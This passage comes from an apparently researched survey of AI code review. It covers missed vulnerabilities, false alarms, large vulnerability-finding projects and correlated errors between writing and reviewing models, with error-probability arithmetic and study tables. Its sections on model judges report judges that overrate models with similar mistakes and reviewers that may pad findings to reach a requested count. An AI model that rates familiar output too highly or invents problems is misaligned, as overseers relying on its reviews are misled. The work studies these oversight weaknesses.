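Amro and Alalfi suggest that the reviewer lacked training data on low-level C and couldn't follow data from one function to another. Their results suggest a simpler explanation for some of the misses. The reviewer skipped Allsafe's manifest, the file that declares an Android app's permissions, because it didn't support that file type. Copilot's chat feature found vulnerabilities when the researchers asked it to review the same file, so GitHub had a model that could recognise these flaws, though the reviewer may have used a different one.

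Copilot made no comments in its first review of dvws-node and seven in its second, some of them about password fields and unsafe input. For the second review, Amro and Alalfi had changed the code slightly and added the prompt "review code". They treat the different results as evidence that Copilot is inconsistent, but the explicit request may have contributed.

The test was harder than ordinary use because the WebGoat pull request contained more than a thousand files, whereas a typical one changes a handful. If the tool limits how much work it does on each pull request, it could have done very little on each file. The study is therefore stronger evidence against submitting a whole project to such a tool than evidence that the tool would miss SQL injection in a ten-line change.

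More recent accounts of these products are more favourable. Daniel Stenberg leads curl's development, a data-transfer program on billions of devices. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that automatic reviewers from Copilot and a competitor, Augment, regularly point out problems that the curl team then fixes, although bugs still get through. The team uses these tools alongside human reviewers.

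Google scans every change to its Chrome browser daily, and reports in *Stronger with every update* (2026) that this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, from reaching users in May 2026. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its reviewing agent, Codex Security, had scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and raised 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings.

Current reviewing models therefore catch security flaws in everyday changes. But these accounts give no miss rate, because they count only the flaws the models caught. OpenAI's totals also include unconfirmed findings, because the agent could test suspected flaws only in some projects.

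### Reviewers that reject sound code

Asking a model to look harder for problems can also make it report problems that don't exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured this with more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. They asked five models whether each solution met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a fix as well. The table shows the HumanEval results, with the false alarm rate first and the miss rate second.

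| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

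Every model missed fewer bugs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, but also rejected more correct code. GPT-4o's misses fell from 4 to 0 out of 164, while its false alarms rose from 43 to 120.

A larger share of flags would be false in most real projects, where bugs are rarer. If 100 of 1,000 functions had a bug, GPT-4o's rates imply that the shortest prompt would produce about 98 correct flags and 236 false ones, so 29% of the flags would be right. The longest prompt would produce 100 correct flags and 659 false ones, so only 13% would be right.

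With the longest prompt, GPT-4o had to give its verdict before the explanation and the fix, so it had not yet written any extra reasoning when it answered. The wording itself probably made the difference, since instructions for what to do if the answer is no may suggest that something is wrong with the code.

Jin and Chen sorted the 4,190 wrongful rejections by the model's stated reason. In almost half, the reason was faulty logic, often without an example of an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it was a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare. They propose running both the original program and the model's fix through tests, which would show that many of these objections are unfounded.

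In an earlier study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) found a similar rate. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge HumanEval's 164 correct solutions and improve them if necessary. GPT-4o accepted only 42% of them, a false alarm rate of 58%, and Gemini accepted 67%. GPT-4o's suggested improvements broke 10% of the correct solutions, and Gemini's broke 12%.

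Both studies tested whether programs worked correctly, so the rates may differ for security reviews. But GPT-4o also raised many false alarms in CoV-Eval, which tested security.

The form of the request can determine how many vulnerabilities a reviewing model reports. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026), ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each wrote three office scripts, such as one that emails a list of people. The researchers then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review each script for common vulnerabilities and list no more than five. It listed five for each of the nine scripts.

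The scripts may all have had at least five vulnerabilities. The findings included some serious problems, such as letting text from a spreadsheet alter an email's headers, but also unused code and a missing time limit. Kahn and Hastings conclude that every script was exploitable, but they didn't attack the scripts or have an expert check the findings. Adding a few scripts that experts had found secure would have shown whether Claude Code was listing problems just to reach a certain number.

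### Searching for old vulnerabilities

The most impressive results come from dedicated searches. In April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video library FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers have since fixed both. Anthropic reported that many of the other flaws were ten or twenty years old.

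Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives the clearest account of how such a search works. Mozilla's engineers had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read risky code and report vulnerabilities, but the models raised too many false alarms for this to be practical. In 2026 the engineers built a system that assigns a model one file, tells it that the code contains a bug, and has it write and run a test case to trigger the bug. The system discards any suspected bug that the model can't reproduce.

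| Organisation | Software searched | Reported result | Means of confirmation | Oldest flaw described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 1,000 open-source projects | 1,587 real flaws among 1,752 checked | Mostly outside security firms | 27 years |
| Mozilla | Firefox | 271 security bugs fixed in version 150 | Test cases run on the browser | 20 years |
| Google | Chrome | Total from models not given | Automatic reproduction where possible | More than 13 years |
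| OpenAI | OpenSSH, GnuTLS, PHP and others | 14 CVEs | Sandbox tests where possible | Not given |

Mozilla's figures are the most convincing because the people who maintain the code confirmed and fixed the bugs. They rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if its symptoms, such as a certain kind of memory error, suggest that an attacker could exploit it with enough work, even if nobody has built a working attack.

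Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two recent versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 combined. That total covers every source, including outside researchers, so it doesn't measure what the models found.

Anthropic's figures are harder to assess. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers 23,019 suspected flaws, of which Mythos rated 6,202 as high or critical. Six outside firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6% real and 62.4% as serious as Mythos had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, and 75 of them had been fixed.

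Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds it odd that so few flaws have been fixed and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. Anthropic's explanation for the delay is reasonable: many maintainers are volunteers with more reports than they can handle, and publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. But outsiders can't check the 90.6% figure until the details are public.

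Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in 113 projects, fewer than Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. This gives VulnCheck good reason to question Anthropic's rate, but it doesn't refute the rate, because a duplicate may be a real flaw that somebody else reported first.

The curl team's experience also suggests that maintainers can judge findings more strictly than outside firms. Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. The team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained. Five findings are too few to estimate a general rate, and curl is unusually well tested.

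Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a larger AI scan of curl that produced 45 findings. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and the remaining one was wrong in a way that made its suggested fix dangerous, since the fix would have created the vulnerability described in the finding. Counting any bug as a correct finding, 91% were correct, but only 11% were correct if the finding had to be a vulnerability.

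### What these discoveries imply about familiar code

The old vulnerabilities are strong evidence that models can find flaws in code like their training data, despite the concern that they learn to treat such code as normal. The source code of Firefox, FFmpeg and OpenBSD has been public for decades, and many other projects contain copies of parts of it, so it was almost certainly in the training data. The models found flaws in it that nobody had noticed before, so they had no warning or fix to memorise.

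A reviewing model can catch flaws in code that no one has ever criticised by applying what it has learned elsewhere. For example, thousands of published fixes explain how a program can write past the end of its memory, and a model that has learned the principle can look for the same error in other code.

The discoveries don't show that a model will notice such flaws in a routine review. The organisations report what their models found, but nobody knows how many flaws the models read and passed over. Mythos found one vulnerability in curl in May. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* reports that by October the next release was due to fix 22, including one Stenberg called rather significant. Some of these may have entered the code after the scan, but it would be surprising if all of them had. Livshits points out that any search has a limited budget, so when a search doesn't find a flaw, it often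 just hasn't reached it.

The flaws found in Mozilla's searches are also mostly unlike the ones that models commonly copy. A memory error can crash the program, so the model can prove that it has found one. Encrypting data in ECB mode or calling a deprecated function doesn't cause a crash, so the reviewer has to recognize it as bad practice without help from running the program.

OpenAI's results do cover some common patterns. Codex Security found a program with certificate checking turned off, the same mistake as the `verify=False` that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 had all failed to flag. A modern reviewer can evidently catch this mistake, but one example doesn't show how often.

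### What accounts for the differences

Comparing Sajadi's warning rates with Mozilla's 271 bugs can't show why the results differ, since the models, the code and the flaws were all different. Experiments that kept the same model and changed one other thing are more useful.

By that standard, the effect of the request has the best support. GPT-4 and the newer agents that Sun's team tested both recognised many flaws only when asked. The 78.7% self-review result is therefore also a limited guide to practice, because the models in that test had been told to review their code. Jin and Chen's work suggests that part of any gain from a stronger request comes from models objecting more readily.

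There is less evidence on whether context helps, but it points in the same direction. Cihan and colleagues had the models judge 492 programs of mixed quality, with and without a description of the task. Gemini's verdicts were wrong 36% of the time with the description and 44% without it. Google now gives its models Chrome's full history of changes and past vulnerabilities, along with files in which developers explain which inputs the program can trust. A separate critic model uses those files to check the findings. Google doesn't report how much each addition helps, but better use of the documentation might have prevented the three false alarms in curl.

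Tools can help a reviewer find flaws as well as confirm them. Providing CodeQL's descriptions raised GPT-4's warnings on rewritten code from 6 of 25 to 20 of 25, an increase that a general request hadn't achieved. Being able to run code probably accounts for much of the fall in Mozilla's false alarms, but Mozilla introduced better models at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

No study here varied only the amount of effort, but the cost of the OpenBSD discovery suggests that effort matters a great deal. VentureBeat reports that the whole search cost about $20,000, while the run that found the flaw cost less than $50. If the other runs cost about the same, the money paid for at least 400. Suppose that each run had a 0.5% chance of finding this particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 400 runs would find it is:

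1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If a model has a 0.5% chance of finding a flaw each time it reads the code, a search that runs it 400 times would find the flaw 87% of the time. An automatic reviewer usually reads a change only once or a few times, so it would almost never catch such a flaw, even with the same model. More runs wouldn't help if the model always treats the pattern as safe.

Claude Mythos doesn't seem to have needed detailed instructions to find vulnerabilities. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, Anthropic gave it a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model then read the source code, identified possible vulnerabilities and tested them on the running software.

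Sources disagree on how much the newer models contributed. Anthropic notes that Mozilla found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos as it had in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla agrees that better models improved every stage of its search, but its engineers were also expanding and refining the system during those months. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than the AI tools the curl team had already used, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes. He acknowledges that those tools had the advantage of running before the easy bugs were fixed.

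How much each factor matters probably depends on the flaw. For well-known patterns such as SQL injection or disabled certificate checks, a clear request and a static analysis tool may account for most of the difference, since even GPT-4 recognised many of them when prompted. When Mozilla directly asked earlier models to find old memory errors in its browser, it received mostly unusable reports, so the later success must owe much more to better models, running the code and repeated attempts.

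## Whether a second model catches what the first one missed

The estimate for the OpenBSD search assumed that each run had an independent chance of finding the flaw. Developers often make a similar assumption when they have one company's model review code written by another's, because they expect the two models to have different weaknesses. But if the reviewer tends to miss the kinds of flaw that the writer tends to make, more flaws will get through than the models' separate error rates would imply. Software engineers studied such correlated misses among human programmers in the 1980s, and the same mathematics applies to models.

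### Why error rates don't simply multiply

Let g(x) be the chance that the writing model puts a flaw in its code for task x, and m(x) the chance that the reviewing model misses that flaw. For a single task, the chance that a flaw gets past both models is g(x)m(x). Averaging over all tasks, which E stands for, gives:

E[gm] = E[g]E[m] + Cov(g, m)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the reviewer tends to do worse on the tasks where the writer does worse, and negative if it tends to do better on them. Multiplying the two average error rates gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero.

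Here is an invented set of 2,000 tasks, half of them easy and half hard:

| Tasks | Number | g | m | Flawed programs | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 800 | 320 |
| All | 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 900 | 325 |

Multiplying the average flaw rate by the reviewer's average miss rate (0.45 × 0.225) would give 10.1% of programs that are flawed and still pass review. The actual share is 325 out of 2,000, or 16.25%, and the difference is the covariance between the two rates. If the reviewer instead missed 40% of the flaws in the easy tasks and 5% of those in the hard ones, its average miss rate would be the same, but only 80 flawed programs (4%) would pass.

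The reviewer's miss rate also depends on whose flaws it reviews. On a general test set with equal numbers of flaws from easy and hard tasks, this reviewer would miss 22.5%. It misses 325 of the writer's own 900 flawed programs, or 36%, because eight in nine of them come from hard tasks. The 36% already includes the correlation, so multiplying it by the writer's 45% flaw rate gives the true share of programs with missed flaws, apart from rounding. A developer who uses the 36% doesn't need a further allowance for shared blind spots. Working out the true share from the 22.5% also requires the covariance. The 21.3% miss rate that Blain and Noiseux found in self-review also includes the correlation, because each model reviewed its own flawed code.

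### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

A positive covariance doesn't require the writer and the reviewer to have learned from the same material. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed this for a method called N-version programming, in which several people separately write the same program and the majority result counts. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. If two programmers are a random sample from that population, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, that is:

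E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

This is the covariance formula with both error rates equal to θ, so the covariance is the variance of θ. A variance can't be negative, so the two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input. If some inputs are harder than others, one program's failure suggests that the input is hard and the other program is more likely to fail too, even if the programmers never met or read the same books.

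*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of independence. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

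The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed in less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened in only about 126 tests. In two of the tests, eight of the 27 programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of those cases. Students at the two universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. They also stress that they tested only one application, and that using several programs may still improve reliability,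 though by less than if the programs failed independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with programs written by agents. The programs' failures were concentrated in a few families of bugs, which reappeared in programs that looked different. Taking the majority result of three programs was still more reliable on average than using a single program.

### Different ways of looking for faults

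Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. Cases that are hard for one method may be easy for another, so the covariance can be negative.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same idea to finding faults, which is closer to code review. The data come from an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway-signalling programs, 27 by reading the code and 36 by testing the programs. From the share of students who missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults would escape two inspections.

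| Inspections | Faults missed, program 1 | Faults missed, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Combining the methods worked better than repeating either one. In the second program, it worked even better than if the two methods had missed faults independently, because readers and testers tended to miss different faults. For example, 15% of readers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of readers and 28% of testers missed another.

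This suggests that a developer who already has one model reviewing the code might gain more from a different kind of check, such as hostile test inputs or a vulnerability database, than from a second model reviewer. The experiment is only an analogy, though, since it involved students and 16 planted faults.

The theory also bears on whether to add a second model or run the first one again. If m_A and m_B are two reviewers' miss rates on each flaw, a standard inequality gives:

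E[m_A m_B] ≤ √(E[m_A²] E[m_B²])

If two runs of reviewer A would miss as many flaws as two runs of reviewer B, one run of each will miss no more than two runs of either, and usually fewer. But if B is much better than A, two runs of B may be the best choice.

### Do different language models make the same errors?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

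| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The comparison with chance exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs.

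Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, and on a third of that 4% they would choose the same wrong answer. They would therefore agree on about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.147 / 0.347, or about 0.42. A value of 0 would mean no more agreement than expected. (The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

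Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

Both teams also tested models as judges of other models' answers, which is closer to review. Earlier work, including a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, had found that models favour their own output, so a common precaution is to use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions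 of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, the link between similarity and scores remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

A judge can overrate another model without favouring a familiar style. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would give the same answer itself. They scored each judge by comparing its own answers with the other model's, and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

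Neither study tested code security. A reviewer also has an advantage over a judge that relies on its own answer, because it can inspect the code for a flaw it might have written itself. The agents in Sun's study did this when they identified about 70% of their own memory errors. The studies are therefore good evidence that models from different developers don't necessarily make independent errors, but they can't be used to estimate the covariance for code review.

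### Claude and GPT-5.5 review each other

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested review directly with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote Python programs for 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems, all released after the models' training cutoffs. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code, and it had to return either the original or a corrected version as the final program. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

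| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

A second model helped in one direction and did harm in the other. The counts behind these rates show why:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
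| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 repaired almost two-thirds of its own failing drafts, so it could often catch its own mistakes. Claude repaired five more of those drafts than GPT-5.5 did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both models repaired only three of Claude's ten failing drafts. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation would predict this, because the problems that Claude, the stronger writer, got wrong were probably hard for both models.

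These counts don't show how often the reviewer recognised a bug, because it had to return a complete program and could have ignored the draft and solved the problem again. Claude may have done this often, since it scored 89.7% as a reviewer, close to its 91.4% as a writer. In one case, Claude fixed a draft only by removing formatting marks that had stopped the test system from reading the program. GPT-5.5 replaced one of Claude's working solutions with a new design that failed.

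Xiang and colleagues recommend using Claude to review GPT-5.5's code, and not the reverse. But on the problems they tested, Claude alone scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, and cost about half as much per task ($0.23 against $0.44). The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of using a different model as reviewer from the benefit of using a better one. They also measured only whether programs were correct, so a program with a security flaw could pass.

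### The 150 planted errors

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) counted the errors that reviewing models found and did not ask them to rewrite anything. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the study's logs, it then planted five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the texts. Claude did so in new sessions, without the conversation that had produced them.

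In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), and both models caught 35 of those 85 (41.2%). Two Claude reviews together found only 42.7% of the errors, a statistically significant difference.

Even so, the two models' misses were correlated. If they had been independent, both models would have missed:

(94/150) × (86/150) × 150 ≈ 54 errors

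They both missed 65. A second model found many errors that Claude had missed, but fewer than its own detection rate would suggest.

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was the better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. On the 29 texts with complete data, one review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 covered 82 of 145 errors, while two reviews by GPT-5.4 covered 76, and the difference wasn't significant. The smallest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude did in a new session, although it came from another company. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer to Claude and GPT-5.4 raised coverage only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

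The evidence for using a different model was even weaker for code alone. On the ten pieces of code, Claude saw only the code and had an F-score of 40.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% when it saw only the code and 37.2% when it also saw the original request. GPT-5.4 did much better than Claude on the tutorials. Song did not test these differences for significance.

The records also have serious problems. The Claude reviews exist only as transcriptions, and there is no raw output to check them against. In one run of a different baseline, Claude reviewed its work in the original conversation, and 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song excluded that run and treats the other Claude records as unverified. GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files in its working folder. Nobody recorded which folder that was, though none of its comments mentioned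 the answer files.

The scoring adds further doubt. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and a comment on the right line could count even if it described the wrong problem. The matching relied partly on Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted Claude's findings and made GPT-5.4's contribution look larger than it was.

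Song also reanalysed public data from another benchmark, in which models looked for errors in other models' answers. In that data, a mixed pair of reviewers found only 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than the model that wrote them found in two reviews, and the difference could have been due to chance.

A different model can also raise new false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models to the models' own training, and 136 of these were claims that some feature or tool did not exist.

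### The case for several agents

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace people as the routine reviewers of code. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and agents can now write code faster than people can read it. Monperrus expects human review of agent-written code to become a formality, with people approving changes because they look right and pass their tests. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes and changes the agents are unsure about.

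To reduce missed flaws, Monperrus proposes having several agents review each change, possibly with different models and prompts, and accepting it only if they all approve. The table applies this to the invented example above and shows the share of all programs that would be flawed and still pass. It assumes that every extra reviewer has the same miss rates of 5% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones, and that the reviewers' misses are independent within each task.

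| Reviewers | Predicted from average error rates | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 2.6% |

Extra reviewers help a great deal here, but the prediction becomes less reliable with each one. With three reviewers, the true share of flaws that all of them miss is five times the predicted share. If the reviewers always missed the same flaws, that share would stay at 16.3% however many reviewers there were. For some flaws the true share could be close to 16.3%, since ten models from different companies largely agreed on the same outdated library versions.

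Requiring every reviewer to approve also increases false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of sound programs, independently of one another, they will together block 27% of them. A majority vote would block fewer, but it can be worse than a single reviewer at catching flaws that each reviewer would probably miss. If each of three independent reviewers has a 60% chance of missing a flaw, the majority will miss it about 65% of the time.

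Monperrus presents no new experiment, and much of the evidence he cites concerns agents' ability to write and repair code. He also describes agent reviews as consistent and deterministic, but in Song's records, if they are reliable, Claude found 56, 37 and 29 of the same 150 errors in three runs.

Monperrus concedes that when models from one family both write and review code, their blind spots may be correlated, so the reviewing model may miss the vulnerabilities that the writing model tends to produce. He proposes using specialised security models for the final check. Such a model may well miss fewer flaws overall, but a general benchmark can't show whether it catches the ones a particular writing model produces. That would require testing it on flawed code from that writing model.

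### The missing test on security flaws

Published security research seems to lack such tests. Kahn and Hastings had Claude Code review scripts by three other models, but they had no independent list of the flaws in those scripts. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) had seven models write programs for the same 81 Python tasks and used CodeQL and GPT-4o to identify the vulnerable programs. GPT-4o, which was also one of the seven models, helped determine which programs counted as vulnerable, so its verdicts can't be used to measure how many flaws it missed.

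Song included a small security audit in which three models searched two C libraries. When two models searched from the same perspective, such as an attacker's or a defender's, both reported only about 15% of their combined findings on average. Nobody checked the findings, so the low overlap could mean that the models complement each other well or that many of the findings were wrong. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that even for writing code, earlier studies had not examined whether different models' programs fail independently.

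A proper experiment would have several models write code for the same security-sensitive tasks. Researchers would confirm the flaws with working attacks or expert review, and make a corrected copy of each flawed program to measure false alarms. Each model would then review every program in a new session, with the same instructions and without being told who wrote it.

The analysis would have to allow for some reviewers being better than others and some writers' flaws being harder to see. Take these invented miss rates:

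| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws written by A | 40% | 30% |
| Flaws written by B | 30% | 20% |

Models A and B both miss more of the flaws in A's code than in B's, by the same ten percentage points, so A's flaws are harder to spot. The models' miss rates on their own code add up to 60%, and so do their miss rates on each other's code. The first total would have to be higher to show that models are worse at catching their own flaws.

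In Xiang's study, Claude and GPT-5.5 each left 70% of Claude's failing drafts unrepaired. GPT-5.5 left 36% of its own failing drafts unrepaired, while Claude left 21% of them. Adding the rates as before gives 106% for self-review and 91% for review by the other model. This suggests a small advantage to using a different model, but the whole difference comes from five of GPT-5.5's drafts.

A reliable answer would need many more flawed programs. Researchers would need roughly 290 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 20% and 30%. Fewer would be enough if both models reviewed the same programs and tended to miss the same ones. Researchers would also need enough examples of each weakness, because two models might miss memory errors independently but miss nearly all the same cases of outdated cryptography.

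Even this experiment wouldn't show whether shared training data caused the correlation, because subtle flaws are hard for any reviewer to catch. To find out, researchers could take two models with different training cutoffs and compare how often each misses functions deprecated between the cutoffs and functions deprecated before both. If the model with the later cutoff did better only on the first group, the difference would probably come from what the models had learned, not from how hard the code was to read.
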